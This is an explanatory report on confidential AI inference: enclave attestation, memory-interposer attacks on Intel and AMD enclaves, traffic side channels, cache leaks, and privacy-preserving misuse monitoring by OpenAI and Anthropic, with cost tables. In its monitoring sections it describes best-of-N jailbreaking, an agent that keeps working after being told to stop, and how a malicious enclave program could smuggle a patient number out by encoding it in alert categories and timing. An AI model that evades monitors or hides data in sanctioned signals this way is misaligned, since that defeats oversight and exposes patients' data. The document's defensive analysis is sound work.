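An attestation check can also accept old evidence. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this problem in Meta's system before the audit. The server's attestation included neither a timestamp nor a random number from the client. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its attestation and encryption keys and impersonated it indefinitely, even after Meta fixed the flaw that allowed the break-in.

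The same audit covered how the client checks whether a server's firmware has the latest security patches. Compromised firmware could report a false version. Meta now has the WhatsApp app compare the reported version with data in a certificate signed by AMD and reject any version below a set minimum.

### Attacks on the memory modules

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory that CPU enclaves use. Each uses an interposer, a thin board that plugs in under a memory module and can read or change the signals passing between the module and the processor. The data in memory is encrypted, but an attacker can still learn about it by watching how the ciphertext changes, or can make the processor use the wrong data.

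| Attack | Memory | CPU enclaves affected | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Redirects memory addresses | About $50 |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Discards some writes | Under $200 |

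WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that the encryption produces the same ciphertext whenever the processor writes the same data to the same address. By watching for these repeats while the processor used its secret keys, the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations.

A thief with such a key can not only read one server's memory but also forge attestations that make a malicious enclave look genuine, according to Phala's notice about WireTap. The fake enclave doesn't have to be on the machine that the attacker tampered with, so a hospital could be tricked into sending its notes to a computer somewhere else even if its usual provider's building is well guarded.

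The attacker needs access that an ordinary hacker doesn't have. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, TEE.fail requires about three minutes of physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. A dishonest data center technician might have both, and so might the company that owns the server.

These interposers fit ordinary memory modules, while an H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, where it is much harder to tap. That doesn't help the hospital much, because the CPU enclave decrypts the notes before they reach the GPU and also holds the keys for the encrypted link between the two.

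### The chip makers' replies and what has changed since

After the 2025 attacks, Intel and AMD said their enclaves are not meant to stop attackers with this kind of physical access. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to address. The chip makers have a point if the customer trusts the cloud company to guard its building. But vendors often promise protection even from the cloud company, which can open its own servers.

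Phala responded to the WireTap attack by moving from SGX to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. The move replaced its older DDR4 servers, but the TEE.fail attack works against TDX on DDR5. It also put more software inside the protected boundary, because a TDX enclave includes a whole operating system.

Until September 2026, DDR5 seemed to block attacks that alter memory, because its command format prevents the trick used in Battering RAM. Then the DDRop researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, found that they could make a memory module ignore a write without the processor detecting it. The processor then reads the old ciphertext, which still decrypts correctly, and treats it as current. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), these enclaves don't check whether memory is up to date,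 a compromise that lets them protect the large memories of cloud servers.

On an up-to-date TDX machine, the researchers used this to read another virtual machine's private memory and to switch it into debug mode. They also overwrote its launch measurement, so an attacker's virtual machine could pass a customer's check as a trusted one. They demonstrated the memory read and the switch to debug mode only in TDX's default memory mode, and an optional mode that adds a cryptographic check on memory may prevent both.

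The makers' position became harder to defend between 2025 and 2026, as the attacks spread to current servers and began to change data as well as read it. A software update can't easily fix memory hardware that never checks for old data. These attacks add little risk if the hospital is mainly worried about remote hackers and curious engineers. But it shouldn't rely on today's CPU enclaves alone for protection from the company that owns the servers, or from a government that can enter the building.

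### Proving where the machine is

A client could reject many forged attestations if it knew that the machine was in a guarded data center. Apple's ledger of servers at Google provides this information for one company's fleet. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a more general scheme called Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses help show that an enclave belongs to a particular cloud operator, even if that operator doesn't support the scheme. A separate academic design, DCEA, has the same goal.

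Cloud companies don't always supply this evidence. The same article reports that Google Cloud's attestation for its Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines had no real endorsement from Google, so a customer could verify the chip but not whose building it was in.

Even with reliable proof of location, the hospital still depends on the cloud company's guards and hiring. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key. They cite Amazon's Nitro System as an example of a cloud that limits its own staff. Amazon designed it to give operators no access to customers' data, wrote that into its service terms and had an outside company review the design. But a contract about guarding machines, even one supported by an audit, covers much less than a contract about everything that happens to a prompt.

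### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Someone watching the network can learn about a conversation without breaking any encryption. A language model usually streams its answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but normally leaves the length of each message and the gaps between messages visible. The patterns of lengths and gaps tend to differ with the subject of the answer.

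In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested how much these patterns reveal. They trained classifiers to pick out encrypted conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering, from conversations about other things. For many of the 28 models they tested from major providers, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations it finds with how often the conversations it flags are on that topic.

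Such a score can overstate how well the classifier works when the topic is rare, so they also estimated its performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about the target topic. For many models, the classifier could be set to raise no false alarms and still find 5 to 20% of the target conversations. An internet provider or government could use it to identify people who ask about a forbidden subject.

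The attack identifies a topic that the observer chose in advance, but it doesn't recover the text. The hospital's summaries may be harder to tell apart than the test conversations, since they all concern discharge notes. Still, an observer who trained a classifier on, say, summaries of HIV treatment might learn something about who was in the hospital that day.

An enclave doesn't hide the sizes and times of messages, because the answer still has to cross the same network. A relay hides a hospital's address from the provider, but someone watching the hospital's own connection can still see the message sizes and times.

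OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to streamed answers, and Mistral added a similar field. McDonald and Bar Or also tested sending tokens in groups and inserting fake packets. Each method made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The hospital could more simply turn streaming off and receive the whole summary at once. An observer would then see only the summary's total length and how long it took. Doctors would have to wait for the complete text, which matters little for a summary of a few hundred tokens.

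### Leaks between customers who share a cache

Other customers of the same service can sometimes learn about a prompt through its KV cache. With prompt caching, a request that begins with the same text as an earlier one gets its first token sooner. A customer who sends a guess and gets an unusually quick reply can infer that someone else recently sent the same text. Kang cites earlier research on this leak and on a different danger, in which a server reuses the wrong cache entries.

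That second danger can put one patient's information into another patient's answer. Kang gives the example of a program that reads cache entries left over from Alice's medical records while it answers Bob. Each of these reads may use a valid memory address, so tools that look for ordinary memory errors won't detect them.

The enclave protects against neither problem, because both customers' requests are inside it. An operator can give each customer a separate cache, or erase the cache after each request as *OpenPcc* does. Both choices slow the service when customers send the same text repeatedly. Separate caches should cause little slowdown for medical notes, which seldom share more than a standard opening with another hospital's requests.

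### Audits, bounties and smaller programs

Audits have found serious problems in these systems before attackers did, as at WhatsApp. But an audit covers only the parts of one version of the code that the auditors had time to read. The teemoon reviewers, who had flagged NEAR AI's missing password, also noted in September that only the proxy protected the control route from outside requests, but they didn't find the flaw in the proxy.

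A bug bounty might have changed the outcome there, but Miller found no private inference provider that offered one. Someone who reads teemoon's public review has little reason to spend a week looking for a hole in the proxy unless somebody pays for it. A bounty looks like one of the cheaper improvements a company that sells privacy could make.

Reducing the trusted computing base leaves less code for reviewers to check and attackers to exploit. A service that always serves the same weights doesn't need a route for replacing them, and it may not need a command shell or a monitoring agent inside the enclave. The inference server is the main obstacle to this reduction. SGLang and vLLM are large and change often, and operators need much of their code to get acceptable speed from the GPU.

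### Proving that the software keeps nothing

Formal verification goes further than an audit by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property on every run the proof covers. Kang presents two designs, Verity and Bastion, that apply formal verification to zero data retention. The aim is to combine a proof of what a program can do with an attestation that this exact program is running.

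Verity is a service designed for verification and built around Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters. Its proof shows that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, so leftovers from Alice's records can't affect Bob's answer. It also shows that the answer returns only through the requesting client's encrypted channel. Other proofs cover how the service starts worker processes and reuses private memory.

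Bastion starts from llama2.c, a small inference engine written in C. Without changing its source code, Bastion's developers proved that the compiled program can't create, alter or delete files, and that it can write its output only to one private channel. The proof applies to any weights in the format of Llama-2-7B, so an operator could install a newly trained version without a new proof. Bastion proves less than Verity, since it doesn't establish that the answer is correct. The software that receives the answer through the private channel also needs to be safe.

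Both designs rely on the enclave's attestation to show that the verified program is running. An attacker who forged an attestation with a stolen key could run a different program, which the proof wouldn't cover. The proofs also hold only if the machine behaves as their mathematical model describes. The hospital's client has to accept only the verified program, or the operator could substitute an unverified one.

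The larger obstacle is scale. A 0.6-billion-parameter model and a small C program are far smaller and simpler than SGLang serving a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on eight GPUs, with closed NVIDIA firmware underneath. But the approach does address the failure at NEAR AI. SGLang had an open route that turned incoming data into running code, so an attempt to prove that it kept prompts private would have failed and exposed the flaw.

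### The same weaknesses in an ordinary API

Most of the software flaws in this section could also occur in an ordinary API. The table compares such an API with an enclave, assuming the enclave's customer encrypts to an attested key and runs the full check.

| Weakness | Ordinary API | Enclave with a checking client |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder at the gateway | Reads every prompt that passes through | Gets ciphertext, sizes and times |
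| Code-running flaw in the inference server | Reads prompts on that server | Reads prompts on that server |
| Provider keeps prompts despite its promise | Customer can't tell | Reviewers can find it if they can read the code |
| Test settings in production | Customer can't tell | Client can refuse, if the attestation covers the settings |
| Operator reads CPU memory | An administrator account is enough | Needs a physical attack or a flaw in the enclave |
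| Packet sizes and timing | May reveal the topic | May reveal the topic |

Attackers target gateways. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who exploited LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, and collected login credentials from exposed AI systems.

Ordinary providers have also broken retention promises. According to Kang, the software company Notion disclosed that Fireworks AI, which runs models for it, had retained data despite a contract for zero data retention. 杨 reports that Together, another large host, disclosed a leak of prompts in June and July 2026. These providers handle far more traffic than the enclave-based ones, so incident counts would be weak evidence of which is safer.

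After a break-in, an ordinary provider can more easily find out which customers were affected, because its engineers can examine a running server freely and search detailed logs. NEAR AI could say only that the attacker "could also have observed" requests on the affected server. An enclave that keeps no logs leaves its operator less evidence to investigate, but it also leaves no old prompts for an intruder to steal.

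Outsiders can learn more about a failure at an open enclave service than at an ordinary API, whose customers usually have to accept the provider's account of what happened. Because NEAR AI had published its configuration files, Miller could trace the missing password through them and show that SGLang was not solely to blame.

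## How can misuse be detected in prompts the provider cannot read?

A provider that can read its customers' prompts can look for people who misuse the model. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "possible cyberattack". Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and reviewers it has approved can read them, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

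An enclave that stops the provider from reading prompts also removes this evidence. If a thief steals a hospital employee's login and uses the model to plan a break-in, the enclave hides the thief's prompts as well as the doctors'.

### Checking one request at a time

Some misuse is obvious from a single prompt, and an enclave can detect it without exposing the prompt to the provider. The operator runs a classifier alongside the main model inside the enclave to check the decrypted prompt and the draft answer. If the prompt asks how to make a nerve agent, the enclave returns a refusal and can then erase the request. Nobody outside needs to learn about it. Google's Private AI Compute already filters answers in a separate enclave.

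Maintaining the classifier is more awkward because people keep finding ways around these filters, so the operator has to update them often. Each update to a measured component has to go through the approval process for new measurements. Tetali lists software updates among the challenges of private safety checks.

The operator also has to decide whether to publish the classifier. Customers can't find out what it looks for unless the operator publishes it, but attackers could then download it and try prompts on their own computers until one gets through.

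### Patterns that need a memory

Other misuse shows up only across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own security staff might ask either question, but together the questions may suggest that somebody is preparing an attack.

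An enclave that erases every request can't make this connection. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can detect behavior over time only if it keeps some information about it.

How much data a misuse detector must store depends on the attack. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version succeeds. Counting blocked requests per account could catch this without storing any text. Detecting the misuse in Houze's example requires at least a record of the topics. Storing the full text gives the most flexibility, because the provider can recheck old conversations when it learns of a new kind of attack, but it also exposes the most data to theft.

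An enclave would have to save this memory in encrypted storage that survives restarts, and share it among all the machines that might handle an account's requests. It would also have to identify which requests come from the same account. Google's phones send requests through a relay with anonymous tokens so that the servers can't easily link them. A service could put a fixed pseudonym inside the encrypted prompt, where only the enclave would see it, but reviewers would then have to confirm that the pseudonym never leaves the enclave.

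### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a system for finding these patterns, called Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the early testers include Microsoft and Databricks. OpenAI describes this sequence:

1. The customer sends a request, and automated checks examine it on its own, as they already do under zero data retention.

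2. The prompt and answer go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and that OpenAI's staff have no copy of.

3. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. These include repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, and an AI agent that keeps working after someone has told it to stop.

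4. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.

5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the content, even when the system has flagged it.

6. The customer investigates with its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI some of the content to appeal a decision or help with an investigation.

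The existing exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material still applies.

OpenAI's August post doesn't mention an enclave or attestation. Private Safety Processing is a separate component from Private Inference, so the safety checks may not run in an enclave. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper for details of one version of the system.

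Some program has to decrypt the stored conversations to compare them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses that "our employees can't see it" is a different claim from "our systems can't see it". OpenAI writes and updates the program, so without attestation the customer depends on OpenAI's promise that nothing else leaves it. An enclave could provide better evidence, because the customer's key service could release the decryption key only to an attested enclave running an approved detector, much as a model owner's key service releases the key to the weights.

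OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers, with written notice. Its documentation describes two alternatives. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. The documentation doesn't state who holds the keys. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. A hospital that has signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can send patient records under either arrangement, so it should find out which one applies to its account.

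### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's first step, in June 2026, was to require businesses that used its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, the company called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" and said it expected the requirement to be unpopular.

In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement that the company designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen logins. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them.

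Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options. If a hospital turns on only customer-owned storage, Anthropic's staff may still be able to review its data.

These safeguards protect the stored copy of a conversation. Unlike confidential inference, they don't put the running model in an enclave or give the client an attestation to check.

Customer-managed keys don't change this. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes a scheme in which the customer creates a key in its own cloud account and Anthropic uses it to encrypt certain stored data. The cloud company logs each use of the key, so the hospital can see that Anthropic used it, but not what Anthropic's software did with the decrypted text. 凤凰网 describes both companies' schemes as a move toward systems in which the provider is technically unable to see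 the data. That overstates what either scheme does, as the two companies have described them.

Accounts of the storage period also differ. The Stack reports that customers can set their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* predicts that the 30-day requirement will remain. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026. Until the system was ready, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, although it had called stored data essential weeks earlier.

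### An attack spread over three accounts

Suppose a thief has stolen the logins of two hospital employees and one law firm employee, and both organizations use the same provider. The thief uses the first hospital login to ask about weaknesses in the hospital's remote-access software. A few days later, the thief uses the second to ask which security tools would detect an unusual connection. The thief then uses the law firm login to ask for a script that copies files in small batches. An IT worker might make any one of these requests, so a check that examines each request separately would probably allow all three.

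| Design | Accounts its automated checks could connect | What the provider's investigators could read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API with 30-day logs | All three | The stored conversations |
| Zero data retention with separate checks | None | None of the conversations |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The two hospital accounts, and the law firm's only if the checks cover several customers at once | The alert's category and severity, plus anything a customer shares |
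| Anthropic's safeguards, with all three options on | The same as for OpenAI's system | Only what a customer shares |
| Enclave that erases each request | None | None of the conversations |
| Enclave with a shared encrypted memory | All three, if both customers' records are in that memory | Whatever signal the approved program releases |

Both companies say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither announcement explains whether the software can compare one customer's records with another's. Without that comparison, a thief can avoid detection by spreading an attack over several organizations. But the hospital and the law firm might object to having one program read their patient notes and case files together.

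The provider could also compare account information. OpenAI's documentation allows it to collect account and usage data that doesn't include customer content. If the hospital's and the law firm's accounts triggered alerts in the same category within days of each other, and both had recently connected from the same unfamiliar network address, an investigator might link the alerts without reading a prompt.

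### Who should hold the evidence

Gogia says the disagreement is about how much of the original text a provider needs besides the alerts. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer.

An alert marked "cyberattack, high severity" could be triggered by a thief or by the hospital's own security team testing its network. An investigator who could read the conversation could often tell which in a few minutes. Otherwise, the provider has to wait for the customer to respond or risk suspending a legitimate account.

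A dishonest customer is a harder problem. If criminals set up a company and open an account, they control the stored conversations and can delete them. They also receive the alerts, so they would learn what had been detected. Approving customers in advance, as OpenAI does for zero data retention, reduces this risk but wouldn't catch every fake company. OpenAI could still act on the category and severity. Anthropic's announcement describes the flags that go to customers but not what Anthropic itself would receive.

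The hospital also has a strong case against letting the provider hold evidence, since nobody can steal or subpoena records from a provider that doesn't have them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that when a court made OpenAI preserve chat logs in the *New York Times* copyright case, OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained whether a court in such a case could obtain logs that a customer stores for safety monitoring.

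Many of the businesses that Anthropic consulted also restrict who may see legal, financial or medical records. They already have staff with permission to see these records, and wanted those staff to review the flags.

That leaves customers with more work. Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation rather than removing it. A large bank may have a security team on duty all night, but a small clinic may not notice an alert until Monday morning. Whichever design it chooses, the clinic could reduce the risk by checking prompts on its own network before encrypting them, though this wouldn't catch a thief who connects from outside that network.

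### What a safety signal can leak

Any alert that leaves an enclave gives the program inside another way to send information out. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse monitoring among the things users of such systems must still trust.

Even a short alert can carry secret information. If each alert has one of 16 categories and one of 4 severity levels, there are 64 possible combinations, so an alert can carry log₂(64) = 6 bits. A ten-digit patient number has 10¹⁰ possible values, or about 33 bits, so a malicious program could encode the number in six false alerts. It could send more information by choosing when to release them.

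Auditors therefore need to check the code that creates alerts as well as the code that handles prompts. The operator can make their job easier by using a fixed list of categories, limiting how many alerts the program may send, and releasing them in batches at set times. Each measure reduces or delays the information investigators receive. The formally verified service Verity would also need a different proof if it sent alerts, because its current proof shows that answers leave only through the requesting client's channel.

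The categories could also be misused. An operator could train the classifier to flag questions about abortion or a political protest and label them with an existing category. This would change the classifier's weights but not its code. A measurement that covers the weights would show that they had changed, but auditors couldn't tell what the classifier now flags by reading them. They would have to test it on many sample prompts, and could still miss a topic they hadn't thought to try.

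### How often the alerts are right

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their systems without publishing how much misuse the systems detect or how often they raise false alarms. Neither company had disclosed its exact criteria or an independent audit when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* was published, which was before OpenAI's white paper was due.

Because serious misuse is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts false. Suppose the hospital's staff have 200,000 conversations a month and five of them belong to an attack. A detector that finds four of the five and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand produces about 204 alerts, of which 200 are false. The hospital's security team would have to examine all 204 to find the four real ones.

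Providers normally improve a classifier by studying its mistakes. If they can't read the flagged conversations, they depend on customers to report which alerts were wrong, and busy customers may not do so. Providers can still test the detector on invented attacks. With the provider's permission, the hospital could also have its security staff act out the theft described above and check whether an alert arrives.

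## What does each option cost a team that needs private inference?

A hospital that wants private summaries has four options. It can call an ordinary API under zero data retention, rent a confidential endpoint, run its own enclave on cloud GPUs, or buy the hardware. The choice affects the price, which models the hospital can use, and who has to fix the service when it fails.

| | Ordinary API, zero data retention | Rented confidential endpoint | Enclave on cloud GPUs | Own hardware |
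|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed and open-weight, with limits on some of the strongest | Mostly open-weight, plus Cohere's | Open-weight | Open-weight |
| Integration work | A contract and account settings | A new web address and a program that checks attestation | Image, measurements, key service and client | Machines and an inference server, plus the enclave work if the team wants one |
| Staff skills | Application development | The same, plus someone who can interpret a failed check | GPU serving, virtualization, security and release engineering | The same, plus hardware and firmware |
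| Faults and updates | The provider | The host, except for the checking program | The cloud company for the machines, the team for everything inside them | The team |
| Evidence for an auditor | The contract and the provider's audit reports | Attestations and, at some hosts, signed receipts | Attestations, source code and release records | Access records and an inspection of the site |

### Zero data retention and the strongest models

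An ordinary API offers the widest choice of models, but zero data retention doesn't always cover the best ones. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models, including Claude Fable 5.2, that the company considers risky enough to need extra monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts to these models and their answers for at least 30 days, even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

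Anthropic's temporary exception for eligible customers now includes Fable 5.2, but only for their internal applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exception. A hospital that has signed Anthropic's agreement for health data also has to check which configurations of these models the agreement covers.

Without that exception, the hospital has to separate its traffic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* tells direct API customers to turn on retention only for the workspaces that use these models, so other workspaces can keep zero data retention. On Microsoft Azure, customers need a separate subscription. This is much less work than running an enclave, but a developer who sends patient notes to the wrong workspace would leave a copy with Anthropic for 30 days.

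### Why closed models stay with their owners

A team that runs its own enclave or hardware can't simply install Claude or GPT because, as Red Hat points out, an administrator might copy the weights. The model's owner could release encrypted weights to an attested enclave, but a customer that owns the server has the physical access needed for the memory attacks that researchers published in 2025 and 2026. A model owner who fears theft therefore has good reason to refuse.

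A model owner that gives up control of the servers may also find it harder to monitor misuse. Closed models are therefore available for confidential inference only where their owners run the service or approve the host. Cohere sells confidential inference for its own models. OpenAI is still testing its version and hasn't announced a price, according to 凤凰网.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That gap may matter a great deal for a hard programming or research task, but an open-weight model may already be good enough to summarize discharge notes. The hospital can test this cheaply before paying for any private service by having both kinds of model summarize invented notes and asking doctors to compare the results.

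### Cost per million output tokens

The price of a self-run service depends on how many tokens the team actually serves in each hour it pays for:

cost per million output tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilization)

Utilization here means the share of the machine's capacity that customers' requests use, averaged over all the hours the team pays for.

In early December 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave charged $115.04 an hour on demand for a server with eight B200 GPUs. In one of their repeated tests on such a server, Asad and Grunseid measured a median of 2,582 tokens per second for MiniMax-M2.7 without confidential mode and 2,510 with it. At those speeds, a million tokens would cost about $12.38 without confidential mode and $12.73 with it, assuming the hourly price is the same for both. CoreWeave's price list doesn't mention confidential mode.

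At full capacity, the protected server produces 2,510 × 3,600, or about 9.04 million tokens an hour. At $115.04 an hour, that comes to $12.73 per million tokens, compared with $12.38 for the unprotected server. Few services run a machine at full capacity around the clock, so the table uses lower utilization. Its last row applies the 39% penalty that Asad and Grunseid measured for a small model on unpatched software.

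| | 60% utilization | 20% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $20.63 | $61.88 |
| Protection, measured penalty of about 3% | $21.22 | $63.66 |
| Protection, if the penalty were 39% | $33.81 | $101.44 |

A 3% throughput penalty raises the cost per token by about 3%, because the team needs 1 ÷ 0.97 = 1.03 times as much machine time. A 39% penalty raises it by 64%, because 1 ÷ 0.61 = 1.64. A fall in utilization from 60% to 20% triples the cost per token, with or without protection. A team with unpatched software and a 39% penalty would therefore pay about half as much per token at 60% utilization as a team with patched software and a 3% penalty would pay at 20%.

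These rates are for one model at one load, with 32 requests in progress, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. With a single request in progress, the protected server produced only 177 tokens per second. At that speed, a million tokens would cost about $181, even with no idle time between requests. With 128 requests in progress, the cost falls to $5.59 per million.

Shorter answers raise the cost per output token, partly because the server has to process a whole prompt for each one. With 256-token answers, which are closer in length to the hospital's summaries, the cost at full capacity is $21.95 with protection and $18.79 without, a difference of 17%.

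### Rental prices and surcharges

Rental prices vary by far more than the 3% penalty. CoreWeave charged $68.80 an hour for an eight-B200 server in December 2025, according to its *Instance Pricing*, so its price rose by 67% in a year. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year contracts for the older H100 also rose, from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour between October 2025 and March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out.

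CoreWeave's spot price for the B200 server is $40.08, which would lower the protected cost at 60% utilization to $7.39 per million tokens. But a cloud company can reclaim a spot machine at short notice, and a confidential replacement takes time to start. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed B200s at $9.86 per GPU-hour in June 2026, or $78.88 for eight, but the smallest order was 16 GPUs for two weeks, or about $53,000.

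Some cloud providers also charge extra for confidential mode. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists an on-demand surcharge of $0.98 per hour for each H100, plus smaller charges for CPU and memory. That is about 12% of what CoreWeave charges for an ordinary H100. On a well-tuned server, the surcharge could therefore cost more than the slowdown from confidential mode.

A team may pay a different surcharge from the on-demand one. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, confidential H100s are available only as spot machines or through "flex-start", which limits each machine to seven days. The surcharge is $0.39 for spot and $0.46 for flex-start. Teams can rent Google's preview machines with the cheaper RTX PRO 6000 on demand, with no confidential surcharge until the preview ends. The H100 and RTX PRO 6000 machines each have only one GPU, so neither could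 run the eight-GPU service in the calculation.

Phala rents out GPUs already in confidential mode. In May 2026 it charged $3.80 an hour for a B200, with a 24-hour minimum. That was far below what Lambda charged for ordinary B200s a month later. A buyer should check whether Phala still offers that price and whether one confidential virtual machine can use several of the GPUs.

For small models with light traffic, CPU enclaves can be more cost-effective than GPU ones in some cases, as Chrapek and colleagues found.

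### What a rented endpoint charges

Cohere offers the best like-for-like comparison because it sells the same models with and without confidential inference. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the company's director of serving inference says the encrypted version costs no more than the standard one "as of today". Cohere may be absorbing the extra cost to attract customers, so the price could change. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment, so a hospital with light traffic might pay for idle hours.

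Comparing prices between two hosts is harder because the price of an open-weight model can depend on its exact version, the length of text it accepts and how far the host has compressed its weights. A buyer has to match all of these before attributing a price difference to the enclave.

Phala charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 for the same amounts in September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A confidential open-weight model can therefore cost a fifth as much as a leading closed model run without an enclave. The choice of model, rather than the enclave, presumably explains most of that gap.

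Suppose the hospital summarizes 1,000 sets of notes a day, and each set is 8,000 tokens long and gets a 300-token summary. That is 8 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens a day.

| Choice | Price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro through Phala | $2 input, $10 output per million tokens | $19 |
| One confidential B200 from Phala, at its May price | $3.80 per hour | $91 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 through the ordinary API | $10 input, $50 output per million tokens | $95 |
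| Eight B200s from CoreWeave | $115.04 per hour | $2,761 |

The eight-GPU server would have to produce about 145,000 summaries a day to match Phala's price for Kimi. The single B200 would need about 4,800 and would probably have to run a smaller model. A shared endpoint is cheap at low volume because many customers split the cost of the same machines.

Anthropic doesn't charge for its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so they wouldn't raise the API bill. But a customer that keeps the monitoring records in its own cloud account pays the cloud company to store and transfer them.

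### Buying the hardware

A team that owns its GPUs avoids sudden increases in rent, but it pays for the machines before they serve any requests. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* estimates ownership cost from the price of the server, power, data center space and the cost of capital. The team must also pay people to maintain the machines. All of these costs continue while the GPUs are idle, so utilization affects cost the same way it does with rented servers.

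A business customer quoted by Tinfoil compared buying "very expensive (and difficult to obtain)" hardware with paying for what it used, and called choosing Tinfoil a "no-brainer". Tinfoil chose which customers to quote, but the reasoning makes sense for a company with modest traffic.

Because the hospital has no outside operator to guard against, it may be able to skip the attestation work and keep its ordinary debugging tools. An enclave becomes useful if the hospital wants to hide notes from its own administrators, or if it serves other clinics that don't trust it.

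If a team wants its own server, it has to maintain the host as well as the protected virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid's test server needed compatible versions of the processor's TDX module, the host's kernel, the virtualization software, the virtual machine's firmware and the GPU driver. A cloud company normally maintains most of these.

### Staff and repairs

The companies that run confidential inference have disclosed little about how many people it takes or how long it took to build. The few public signs, such as Tetali's dedicated team at OpenAI and the length of Google's outside audit, suggest that the work requires specialists. A small service could manage with far less staff and time than either company, but there are no public figures for how much less.

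Getting a protected GPU running is the easy part. Following Google's setup guide, an engineer creates the machine, logs in, installs the GPU driver, turns on an encryption module and persistence mode, and restarts. The team still has to build the locked image and the key service.

After launch, the team has to keep the service running through planned and unplanned interruptions. Google's commands set the confidential machine to stop when the host needs maintenance, so the team needs a second machine to avoid an outage. Somebody must also be on call who can tell a broken GPU from an expired certificate, and who won't turn off the check to restore service. The team needs more than one such engineer to cover vacations.

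A rented endpoint needs much less staff time, and Tinfoil's software libraries run the attestation check automatically. But the hospital still depends on a small supplier. When OpenRouter disconnected Phala in November, customers with no other confidential host had to find one quickly or send their prompts somewhere less private. The hospital should set up and test a second host in advance.

### What regulators and auditors ask for

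The regulated companies that Anthropic consulted limit who may see sensitive records, and they may also have to notify their customers and change contracts when a new supplier stores their data. As the companies described them, these rules don't require an enclave, but an enclave could help a company comply by reducing the number of people who can read the data.

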